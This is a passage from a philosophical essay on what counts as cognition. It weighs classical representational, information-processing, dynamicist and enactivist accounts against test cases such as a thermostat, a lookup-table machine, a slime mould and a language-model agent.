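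The two machines give identical answers for numbers from 0 to 99, so the difference between them is internal. In the table machine, "47" is only the name of a row, and nothing relates it to 48 or 74. The column machine has separate states for the 4 and the 7. Each state stands for a number, its position shows whether it counts tens or units, and the same rule applies to it wherever it occurs. The machine also produces a state that was not in the question, the carried 1, and uses it correctly by treating it as a ten. The column machine therefore has representations with parts and a procedure that operates on those parts.

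The column machine also looks up its digit facts, so the contrast is not absolute. Yetman (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Representation in large language models*, using a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. He adds that both computers and human brains rely on memorised answers for some tasks.

A machine's mistakes can show which method it uses. If one entry in the big table is wrong, one sum comes out wrong. If the column machine has stored 7 + 8 as 16, it gets 199 of the 10,000 sums wrong, because it makes the mistake whenever it adds 7 and 8, in that order, in the units or the tens. In the symposium by Bayne and colleagues, Richard Byrne recommends this kind of error analysis for finding out how a brain encodes what an animal knows, and says that biologists seldom use it.

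A pocket calculator also uses a general procedure to add, but few people would credit it with cognition. Defenders of the classical account can either accept the calculator as a very small cognitive system or require something more than structured computation for cognition.

### Concepts and models

In the same symposium, Tim Bayne argues that processes such as remembering and perceiving are cognitive to the extent that they use concepts, which have two crucial features. Concepts can be systematically recombined, so if Juliette can think that the lion wants to eat her, she must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion. They are also independent of the stimulus, so she must be able to represent a lion when no lion is there. The calculator recombines digits but lacks this independence, because it represents 47 only when someone has entered 47 or a sum that leads to it. Bayne thinks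 any definition of cognition involves some stipulation, and he offers these features as the theoretically interesting core of cognition, not as the meaning of the word.

Barbara Webb's criterion is that "cognition is the ability to use a model." She takes it from AI research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, and looks ahead through possible sequences of actions to find one that reaches its goal.

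Suppose an animal has learned that the left path at a fork leads to berries, worth 10 to it, and the right path to nuts, worth 4. It then eats the same kind of berries elsewhere and they make it ill. If it is a model-free learner, its stored value for "left" is still 10, so it goes left until enough disappointing trips have lowered the number. If it has a model, it can work out on its first return to the fork that left leads to berries, that berries are now worth nothing, and that it should go right. Webb thinks that when an animal can do this, we can start to say that it knows what it is doing.

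The two kinds of learner resemble the two adding machines. The model-free learner looks up a stored answer, while the model-based learner works one out from parts it can reuse for other goals.

Neither Bayne nor Webb uses human performance as the standard. Webb's criterion comes from engineering, so it applies to machines unchanged. A chess program that searches through possible moves and replies seems to meet it, although Webb was writing about animals and does not discuss this case. A critic might object that the program's states are about chess only because its programmers and users treat them that way.

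### Whose content is it?

This objection is the basis of the main restriction on the classical account. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argue that cognitive states must involve underived content, which is meaning that does not come from a user or designer. Printed words and the numerals on a calculator's display have derived content, because they mean what they do by convention. But a brain state that is part of someone's thought that the cat is on the mat does not get its meaning from convention.

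Adams and Aizawa were arguing against the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that his beliefs are partly in it. Adams and Aizawa count such tools as non-cognitive, but they do not think cognition has to be inside a skull. They say all known cases happen to be, so their restriction does not exclude machines in principle.

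In a later chapter, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa give a reason to think that the content of thoughts is not conventional. People can set up a convention only if they can pick out the sign. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it cannot decide what the firing of certain neurons will mean, because nobody can identify the relevant firing without first inferring what the person is thinking.

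Clark offers the counterexample of someone who, while solving a problem, pictures two overlapping circles that stand for sets with members in common. The picture is part of their thinking, but the overlap gets its meaning from a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention gives circles on paper their meaning, but that the mental image may get its meaning in some other way. People would not have the image if nobody had invented the convention, but they also would not have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car. This historical dependence does not make the image's content derived.

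If convention does not supply this content, something else must. Adams and Aizawa list several theories and leave the choice open:

- Fred Dretske holds that a state means something if it has the function, within the system, of indicating that thing.
- Fodor holds, roughly, that a symbol means "horse" if there is a law by which horses cause it, and if anything else that causes it (such as a cow on a dark night) does so only because horses do.
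- Ruth Millikan appeals to a history of selection.
- The philosopher John Searle treats content as an intrinsic causal property of things like brains.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, calls the lack of a settled theory a "glaring hole", because the restriction cannot work without one. He adds that, as Adams and Aizawa concede, derived and underived content differ only in how a state gets its content, and he concludes that the distinction is not important for cognition. This is a serious objection, because a state could play the same part in a computation wherever its content came from. But if derived content is enough, then the calculator computes over representations in the full sense, and we need some other reason to exclude it.

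Adams and Aizawa also require that cognition involve the right kind of causal process. They point out that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, whereas DVD players and other consumer electronics cannot. They infer that brains process information differently. AI systems can now do all three, so these examples no longer separate brains from machines. The processing may still differ, but Adams and Aizawa would need to show that the difference matters to cognition.

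### The Chinese Room

The most famous argument against machine understanding also concerns where meaning comes from. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other cognitive states. He does not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example is a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger.

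Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to send out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by shape. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The rulebook can contain any program, so the room doesn't have to work like Blockhead, which only searches a list of conversations.

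The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the argument in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version:

1. Programs are purely formal: they deal with the form of symbols and not their meaning.
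2. Human minds have meaningful contents.
3. Form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the premise that form is not enough for meaning. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that beings made of other materials might think too, just as something might photosynthesise without chlorophyll. But he claims that a program alone cannot produce thought.

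According to the **systems reply**, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks. David Cole asks us to imagine someone asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind created by the running program, and Searle could be as unaware of it as he is of the workings of his own neurons. Cole's example shows that "Searle does not understand" does not entail "nothing in the room understands", a step the argument needs.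 It does not establish that a second mind exists. Searle objects that by this reasoning his stomach might understand things, since it too processes information under some description. That is a fair challenge to those who think running any program is enough for understanding, but much less so to those who think it takes a particular kind of program.

Other critics deny that a running program is purely formal. A program does nothing by itself, but a computer running it is a physical system with causes and effects. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle would reply that water pipes could run the same program as a computer, and that pipes obviously understand nothing. He uses this example to reject the suggestion that a computer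 would understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

Two thought experiments question how far we should trust our intuitions here. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for us to see. Pylyshyn imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this consequence, but he would then have to explain what the cells had been contributing.

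For the cognition thesis, the most useful response is the **robot reply**. Its defenders concede that a program shut in a room does not understand, but propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols that he doesn't understand. Fodor grants that a man shuffling papers inside the robot is the wrong kind of connection, but rightly denies that this rules out every other kind. Searle is also right that the formal program doesn't determine what its symbols are about, since the same procedure for addition could count sheep or coins. Defenders of the robot reply therefore give up the claim that the right program is always enough, but can still hold that a computer could understand.

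In his later work, Searle ties understanding closely to consciousness. If "understanding" means a conscious grasp of meaning, the Chinese Room argument has little bearing on whether a machine can learn, remember or reason. Adams and Aizawa, who also insist on underived content, explicitly allow for cognitive processes without consciousness.

### The four test cases

To apply the classical account, we need a way to recognise a representation. Yetman proposes that a state is a representation if it meets four conditions: it carries information about some feature, the system can use that information, using it lets the system deal with the feature reliably even when circumstances change a little, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who finds their way with it, but not for someone who uses it to mop up milk. Other philosophers add that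 a representation must be capable of being wrong.

McCarthy's thermostat arguably has a representation by these standards. Its sensor responds to the temperature, switches the heating and keeps the room steady in varied weather, and it can misrepresent the room's temperature if someone holds a match under it. But the thermostat has almost nothing to compute. Its state has no parts to recombine, it cannot represent a temperature that it is not sensing, and it does not look ahead, so it fails Bayne's and Webb's criteria. Its content also seems to be derived, since engineers gave the sensor its function. Searle says that any theory that implies thermostats have beliefs is false, though he admits that he gives no argument for this.

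The **lookup-table machine** is the conversational version of the big addition table. It retrieves whole lines, whose content comes entirely from the people who wrote them, and works nothing out from their parts. On the classical account, it therefore lacks cognition, however sensible its conversation. Adams and Aizawa say that cognitive scientists generally reject purely behavioural conceptions of cognition because giant tables might satisfy them. Nobody could build such a machine, so its imagined success does not refute Newell and Simon's empirical claim about the systems we find in the world.

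When a slime mould solves a maze, its tubes are themselves the route, and there is no sign that it manipulates anything that represents the route. The computer simulation does contain numbers that stand for tube widths, but only because a programmer uses them that way. The classical account therefore denies that path-finding is cognitive in either the mould or the simulation, at least if it requires underived content. Habituation is a better candidate for representation, since the retained quinine might serve as a record. Any content in this record is presumably the mould's own, because nobody assigned it. But there is no evidence that the mould recombines such records or uses them to plan, so it too fails Bayne's and Webb's criteria.

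Whether the **language-model agent** counts as cognitive depends first on whether the model has representations. If it produces text only by retrieving and stitching together memorised patterns, it is in the same category as the lookup-table machine. Yetman argues from experiments on the internals of language models that some of their behaviour does depend on representations, but he remains neutral on what those representations represent.

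Having representations would not necessarily meet Bayne's or Webb's criteria. If a model answers "lion" when asked for the largest cat in Africa, that is some evidence of independence from the stimulus, because the answer is not in the question. When the agent looks for the cause of a crash, it may predict what will happen if it deletes a certain file before choosing its next step. If the prediction guides that choice, the agent appears to be using a model in Webb's sense.

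The verdict also depends on whether the content is the model's own. The words it prints have derived content, as all English words do. Its internal states are different, because nobody assigned them meanings. An algorithm adjusted the weights, and researchers have to investigate what the resulting states stand for. The training text does depend on human conventions, but by the reasoning in Adams and Aizawa's reply to Clark, that dependence is historical and does not make the states' content derived. They were writing about people, so applying their argument to models is an inference, and the states may still have no content at all.

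Theories of content differ on whether an AI system's internal states represent anything. On Dretske's or Millikan's theory, training might give a state the function of indicating something, because training keeps the weights that reduce errors. A critic could say that this function comes from the developers, who chose what to train for, just as a thermostat's function comes from its engineers. But a breeder also chooses which dogs to mate, and we don't conclude that a bloodhound's perception of a scent has borrowed content. A model trained only on text is connected to horses solely through what people have written about them, and it is unclear whether so indirect a connection is enough for the model to represent horses on Fodor's theory. Searle would deny that the system's states have content of their own unless someone showed that its hardware has the causal powers of a brain.

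A model connected to tools can read a file, respond to its contents and alter it, which is what Newell and Simon mean by designation. So even if the model's states are not about horses, they could be about files and error messages. Experiments can help establish whether a model has representations, but they cannot settle whether the content is the model's own until philosophers agree on what gives a state content of its own.

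## Cognition as information processing

Many psychologists and biologists define cognition as the handling of information. Their definitions don't specify where a system's states must get their content, so a system can qualify even if its states have only borrowed meaning, or none. These definitions cover machines more easily than the classical account does, and may cover them too easily.

### The broad definitions

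Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which many regard as the founding book of its field, defines cognition as all the processes that transform, reduce, elaborate, store, recover and use sensory input. As Thomas Suddendorf notes in the symposium by Bayne and colleagues, Neisser added that these processes can run without relevant stimulation. The definition includes perception, which some researchers separate from cognition. David Brainard, another contributor to the symposium, studies how things look to people and tries to design experiments in which memory and decision-making do not affect the results.

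Richard Byrne defines cognition as all activities and processes concerned with acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, without mentioning any particular kind of system. Sara Shettleworth defines it as the mechanisms that let animals take in information from their surroundings, process and store it, and act on it, but the word "animals" is easy to replace. *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition* quotes her definition with "living things" instead and applies it to bacteria. Substituting "systems" would be just as easy and would make the definition cover machines.

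In *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (2021), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka define a cognitive system as one that can learn. They argue there and in *Living and Experiencing* that learning includes or makes possible all the other capacities usually listed as cognitive. They count all living systems as cognitive but not all as sentient, and remark that learning machines are fairly easy to build, whereas sentient machines do not exist. Psychology Today's *Where Do Cognition and Consciousness Begin?* presents a fuller version of their view, in which cognition is the capacity to learn from experience "in a value-sensitive way". The system has to distinguish what is beneficial from what is harmful and behave accordingly. This version explicitly includes artificial learning systems.

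In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles defines cognition as a process that "interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Cognition in this sense does not require consciousness. For example, people avoid stepping on a snake faster than they could consciously decide to, and they can learn to anticipate a pattern they cannot describe, as their response times can show. Her five criteria for cognition are sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Interpreting means selecting among options, so an interpretation can be wrong.

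Hayles concludes that language models meet a modified version of all five. They cannot sense their physical surroundings, but Hayles says they sense a "conceptual environment" built from their training texts. They anticipate how people will react, and they learned to use language from examples. Hayles also lists what they lack, including bodies, emotions, desires and any memory of a session after it ends.

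Some of these matches are loose. A model does not sense its training texts when it answers a question, so the user's prompt is a better candidate for what it senses. Hayles argues that models are flexible because their replies change with the context and vary when someone repeats the same prompt. The change with context is much better evidence. The variation between repeats comes from random selection among likely tokens, and a thermostat's behaviour would also vary if it included a random step.

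### Information, computation and representation

All these definitions depend on the word "information". Many writers treat information processing and computation as the same thing, as *Biological information* does. In *Computation vs. information processing*, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino (2010) argue that the two are different, and that neither is the same as using representations.

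In the generic sense, computation is the manipulation of states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. The states need not mean anything. A computer can alphabetize a list of meaningless strings just as it can a list of English words.

"Information" has several senses. Shannon information is a reduction in uncertainty about which of several possibilities has occurred. It depends only on probabilities, so a nonsense string can carry more of it than the word "avocado" if the string was less expected. Semantic information is about something. Smoke carries natural semantic information about fire because fire causes smoke. The words "there is a fire" carry non-natural semantic information by convention, and they mean the same thing even when there is no fire. Because non-natural information can be false, Piccinini and Scarantino equate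 it with representation.

They illustrate the differences with the sentence "I have a toothache". Saying it produces Shannon information if some sequences of letters were more probable than others. It carries natural information about a toothache only if saying it is reliably connected with having one. It carries non-natural information because of what it means in English, even when the speaker is lying.

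Piccinini and Scarantino have given two accounts of how reliable the connection must be for natural information. In *Computation vs. information processing*, natural information has to be true, so spots cannot carry the information that a patient has measles unless the patient has measles. On the more lenient view in *Information processing, computation, and cognition* (2010), spots carry natural information about measles if they make measles more likely, even in a patient who turns out not to have it. A doctor who relies on the spots in such a case may be mistaken, but the spots themselves are not.

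The three notions are related but not equivalent. In a later chapter, *Computation and information*, Piccinini and Scarantino argue that all processing of semantic information is computation in the generic sense, because the particular material that carries information never matters. Not all computation processes semantic information, since a computer can sort meaningless symbols. A system can also process natural information without having any state that could be false. Taken at face value, the broad definitions therefore require less than the classical account, which requires representations.

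### The thermostat in numbers

Shannon's measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information. It is the uncertainty about the first thing minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, after observing the second. Suppose that a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, and that whichever it is, a thermostat's switch is in the right position (on for cold, off for hot) 90 per cent of the time. Before anyone looks at the switch, the uncertainty about the room is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is

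−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The switch therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the room. The same calculation for other switches gives these results:

| How often the switch is right | Information about the room |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

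In the last row, a switch that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, because anyone who knew about the fault could read it in reverse. Shannon information does not distinguish a working thermostat from one with its wires crossed, which would heat a hot room. To call the second one faulty, we have to say what the switch is supposed to indicate, and the probabilities alone do not determine that.

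The 90 per cent switch also carries natural information in the lenient sense, because the probability that the room is cold is 0.5 overall but 0.9 when the switch is on. It carries none in the strict sense, because it is sometimes on in a hot room. But the strict sense would also exclude much of what animals get from their senses, so the strict sense is a poor basis for a definition of cognition.

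On the bare definition, a system is cognitive if it acquires, stores, transforms and uses states that correlate with something else. McCarthy's thermostat therefore counts as cognitive. Like other thermostats, it acquires such a state through its sensor, transforms it into a switch position and uses that to control the heating. It also stores a state, because it leaves the heating unchanged between its two limits, and the switch position there depends on which limit the room reached last.

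### The triviality objection

If thermostats count as cognitive, so does a toilet cistern, whose float tracks the water level and shuts the valve when the tank is full. Barbara Webb complains that people can view almost any behaviour through a "cognitive lens". She cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have a sensor and a motor on each side and steer towards or away from things. With a few more connections between sensors and motors, their behaviour might look considered and intelligent, although each response still follows directly from a stimulus.

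The objection is that calling a system cognitive in this sense tells us almost nothing about it. The cognition thesis would be true but uninteresting, since nobody doubts that systems with different structures can process information.

Some researchers accept such a wide scope. Solé and colleagues apply their graded definition to cells, swarms, artificial neural networks and networks of people and technology. A thermostat could then be at the bottom of the scale. But the scale cannot be based on how much information a system carries, because computing an answer often means discarding information. Two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability together carry 2 bits. *Biological information* calculates that if a circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, its output carries 0.81 bits. A pair of wires that copies both inputs preserves all 2 bits but computes nothing.

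### Four repairs

Other researchers narrow the definition by adding a requirement. The table shows whether the test cases meet each definition, and most of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Lookup-table machine | Slime mould | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare definition) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive use, for any goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
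| Adaptive use, for survival or reproduction | No | No | Yes | No |
| Learning, as a lasting change in the system | No | No | Yes | Yes, if training counts |
| Flexibility | No | Depends on the test | Yes | Yes |
| Value, as a standard that guides learning | No | No | Yes | Yes, if training counts |
| Value, as the system's own survival | No | No | Yes | No |

**Adaptive use** is part of Heyes's liberal sense of cognition. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* builds a similar idea into its definition of information, as "a difference that makes a difference for the regulation of system–environment interactions". This excludes footprints in sand, which correlate with a walker's route but regulate nothing. It does not exclude thermostats, because they regulate temperature. If "adaptive" means helping an organism to survive or reproduce, no machine qualifies, including the thermostat. That would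 rule out cognition in AI by definition, unless someone first argued that information processing must serve survival to be cognitive.

Requiring **learning** is a better way to exclude the thermostat. But if learning is just a change in behaviour caused by past experience, the lookup-table machine seems to learn too. If a user gives their name, the machine can use it ten lines later. The machine has not changed, though, because its list already contained a reply to every conversation in which someone gives that name. A lasting change in how the system responds is therefore a sensible requirement. Slime moulds probably meet it by habituating rather than by solving mazes.

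A language model's weights change during training but usually stay fixed when people use it. This raises the question of whether a finished model can learn or is only the product of a process that shaped it. Hayles describes a similar case in which researchers repeatedly gave bacteria two sugars, lactose and then maltose. Over generations, the bacteria evolved to activate their maltose genes as soon as they detected lactose. Hayles calls this adaptation rather than full cognition because the change was genetic.

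Training resembles learning more than it resembles this kind of evolution, because training modifies one continuing network in response to its own errors, whereas evolution replaces individuals with their descendants. It would also be odd to say that cognition stops when learning does. Hayles mentions Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could no longer form new long-term memories, and nobody would conclude that he had stopped thinking. So training is a good reason to say the agent has learned, even if its weights are now fixed. But the learning requirement is still easy to meet, because a thermostat that adjusts its schedule to a household's habits would also meet it.

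*How we understand cognition*, from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, includes **flexibility** in its working definition, which requires behaviour that is "more than mere reflexes". The definition first refers to "systems", but the explanation that follows returns to the human case by mentioning the needs of "the cognizing person".

It is hard to say how much variation counts as flexible. Hayles's example of a system without cognition comes from an 1853 experiment in which Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. Each frog tried to wipe the acid off with a leg, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, the frog used the other. Hayles calls this response inflexible and automatic, though switching legs looks rather flexible. Hayles does see cognition in tree-frog embryos that hatch early when a snake attacks their eggs, but early hatching could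 equally be a second fixed response. Without a threshold, people can apply the criterion to suit their expectations.

A thermostat with two responses fails any reasonable threshold for flexibility, and an agent that tries a new explanation after each failed test should pass. The lookup-table machine passes if flexibility means having a suitable response to many situations, but not if the system has to work out the response.

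According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, **value to the system** can be inherent in the processes by which an organism preserves itself, even if good and bad outcomes do not feel different to it. A slime mould that moves towards food meets this condition because finding food helps it stay alive. A trained network does not meet it. If the network predicts the next word badly during training, an algorithm alters its weights, but the network does not starve or fall apart. Performance can affect whether a model continues to exist, since its developers might delete a poor one, but the model does not keep itself running through what it does with information, as the mould does by feeding.

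On a weaker reading, value is any standard of better and worse that shapes what the system learns. A trained network meets this condition, because training strengthens whatever reduces its errors or raises its reward. This is presumably why the version in Psychology Today can include artificial learning systems. The standard belongs to the developers, and lower error is good for them, not for the network. The network still meets the weaker reading, but that reading isn't really about value to the system. Defenders of the stronger reading need to explain why a system must have something at stake before its learning counts as cognitive.

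### Cognition as an approach

Byrne would avoid most of this sorting. He regards cognition as an approach to explaining behaviour, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask which animals are cognitive. He compares this to looking for an experiment to show whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics, which would not help physicists. He recommends the cognitive approach for all species, but calls this a personal conviction that could be wrong.

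Researchers who take this approach ask what an animal represents and in what form, because the form affects what the animal can do. Byrne gives the example of an animal that represents cold only as an unpleasant sensation, and so can learn to avoid places where it felt cold. If it instead represents cold as a point on a scale from very cold to very hot, it has more options, such as moving about or huddling with others to warm up.

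For machines, we would ask questions of this kind instead of "Is it cognitive?" A thermostat's switch has two positions, so it cannot distinguish a chilly room from a freezing one, and there is little more to find out. We could ask whether the language-model agent keeps track of which explanations for a crash it has already ruled out, whether it can combine clues from two files, and what its mistakes reveal about how it encodes this information. The cognition thesis would become the claim that this approach can explain the behaviour of many structurally distinct systems, and we would judge it by the quality of the explanations.

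But Byrne's comparison with physics also suggests an objection. Newtonian mechanics works well for apples and badly for electrons because of what apples and electrons are like. If the cognitive approach explains a great deal about a language model but nothing about a thermostat that a wiring diagram doesn't already explain, some difference between the two systems is presumably the reason. People who ask whether a machine is cognitive may well be asking about that difference.

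## Cognition as self-organisation and as a property of living things

Some researchers think neither representation nor information distinguishes a cognitive system from a thermostat. Dynamicists emphasise how a system and its surroundings continuously change each other, while defenders of life-based accounts emphasise that organisms produce and maintain themselves. Both groups distrust the comparison of minds with computers, but they disagree about whether a machine could have cognition.

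### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's steam engine governor to show what an alternative to computation could look like. A steam engine that drives looms slows down when workers connect another loom, and speeds up when they disconnect one. The governor counteracts this. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

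Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imagined computational one, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equation for the arms:

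d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, l is the arm's length, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of the engine. The constant n relates the engine's speed to the spindle's, so the spindle turns at nω. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging for ever. When the arms have settled, both derivatives are zero, and dividing by sin θ leaves

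cos θ = g/(l(nω)²).

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. At 50 turns a minute the spindle's speed is 5.24 radians per second, so cos θ = 9.8/(0.5 × 27.4) = 0.715 and the arms settle at about 44 degrees. At 60 turns a minute the speed is 6.28 radians per second, cos θ is 0.496, and the arms settle at about 60 degrees. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down.

The engine's speed changes at a rate proportional to the turning force of the steam minus that of the workload, and the force of the steam depends on the angle θ. So the speed and the angle continually affect each other.

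Weinberger thinks it is more accurate to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand than to say, as most descriptions do, that it holds the engine at a constant speed. Weinberger points out that it cannot keep the speed constant, because its arms both sense the speed and move the valve. The valve can only open wider if the arms drop, and the arms only drop if the engine slows, so a heavier load always means a slightly lower speed.

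### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder claims that the governor controls the engine without representing its speed. He notes that the standard explanations never mention representations. He adds that a correlation between the angle of the arms and the engine's speed would not amount to representation, and that the two don't even correlate while the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind. His main reason is that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he considers too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

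In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does stand in for the flywheel's speed. The speed cannot open a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode it in a form the valve linkage could use. Bechtel agrees that correlation alone is not enough for representation, but argues that the angle qualifies because the linkage also uses it. In his view, the lag only means that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, and a representation has to be capable of error. He also sees no reason why something cannot stand in for a thing it affects.

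Bechtel has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it supports only a modest conclusion. The angle's content comes from Watt's design, so it is derived, like that of a thermostat's switch. Weinberger's analysis also raises a problem that Bechtel does not discuss. When the engine is running steadily, the workload determines both the angle and the speed, so the angle corresponds to the workload as reliably as to the speed. To say that the angle represents the speed, we have to appeal to what Watt wanted it for.

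Dynamicism does not depend on this argument. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port allow that a dynamical system can contain representations. They insist only that the rules governing its behaviour apply to numerical quantities, not to the representations as such.

A bigger problem is scope, because the governor is in constant contact with the engine, while much of what we call cognition concerns absent things. Bechtel mentions long-range planning as a task that may need higher-level representations. Another example is a scrub jay that goes back for larvae it buried days ago. A dynamicist can describe the jay's brain with differential equations, but some of the variables would presumably have to stand in for the larvae.

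Dynamicism also needs to specify which dynamical systems are cognitive. A swinging pendulum obeys an equation similar to the one for the governor's arms, and van Gelder offers even the governor only as a model of how cognition might work, without claiming that it has cognition. He and Port do say that the cognitive system includes the nervous system, body and environment, which makes the body part of cognition.

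### What kind of body?

Proponents of embodied cognition think that cognition depends on the body, but "embodiment" can mean several things. If it only means having physical parts, every computer is embodied. If it means having sensors and limbs, so that a system's movements change what it senses, then robots qualify, including those now controlled by the same kind of network as a language model. Enactivists usually require a body that the system itself produces and maintains.

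This requirement goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes and marks itself off from its surroundings. The standard example is a cell, whose chemical reactions produce both the molecules that take part in them and the membrane that holds those molecules together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself. *Cognition and Intelligence* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2025) quotes Maturana and Varela's conclusion that "living as a process is a process of cognition".

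Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed the idea in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), a founding work of enactivism. Enactivists think that an organism's needs and activities determine what in its surroundings is significant, and they call this process sense-making. On this view, the organism does not passively receive information about a ready-made world.

### From staying alive to things that matter

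In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out conditions for being an agent that contain most of the enactivist argument. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain these conditions with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. With the step to cognition added, the argument runs as follows:

1. The bacterium's metabolism continuously produces its parts, including its membrane. If this activity stopped, the bacterium would cease to exist.
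2. Some things therefore help it to continue and others threaten it. Sugar is good for it and a poison that damages its membrane is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks.
3. The bacterium regulates its contact with its surroundings accordingly, by swimming to where there is more sugar.
4. Sugar therefore matters to the bacterium, and responding to what matters is the most basic form of cognition.
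5. A system that does not produce itself has nothing at stake, so nothing matters to it and it has no cognition.

The first three steps are plausible. They explain how success can differ from failure without a designer or user setting the standard, which theories of representation have trouble explaining. But the word "matters" in step 4 is easy to misread. Sugar matters to the bacterium in that the bacterium needs sugar to survive and behaves accordingly. This does not imply that it cares about sugar or feels anything.

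Step 5 does not follow from the others. Even if self-production is one way to have something at stake, there may be others. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves argue that a person's habits form a network that sustains itself through activity and has its own norms. For example, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is trying to be a good philosopher, not to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros have living creatures in mind, but their description of these habits doesn't mention metabolism, so it might also fit a machine.

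Step 5 also assumes that a system must have something at stake to have cognition. Steps 1 to 4 suggest that cognition could have begun with organisms responding to what they needed, but they do not show that a system must have needs to remember, learn or draw an inference.

### Starting from bacteria

Defenders of life-based accounts disagree about whether all living things have cognition. Maturana and Varela equate living with cognition. Others say that self-production is necessary for cognition but not sufficient, because researchers have built self-maintaining computer models that nobody regards as cognitive. One proposal is that the system must also readjust its own workings through metabolism. Thompson doubts that the distinction matters much, since living things have both.

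Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of minimal cognition*, look for the simplest case of cognition, which they describe as sensorimotor coordination. A swimming bacterium is a good example, because what it senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next. A cell that only changed its internal chemistry in response to a new food would be alive but not cognitive in this sense.

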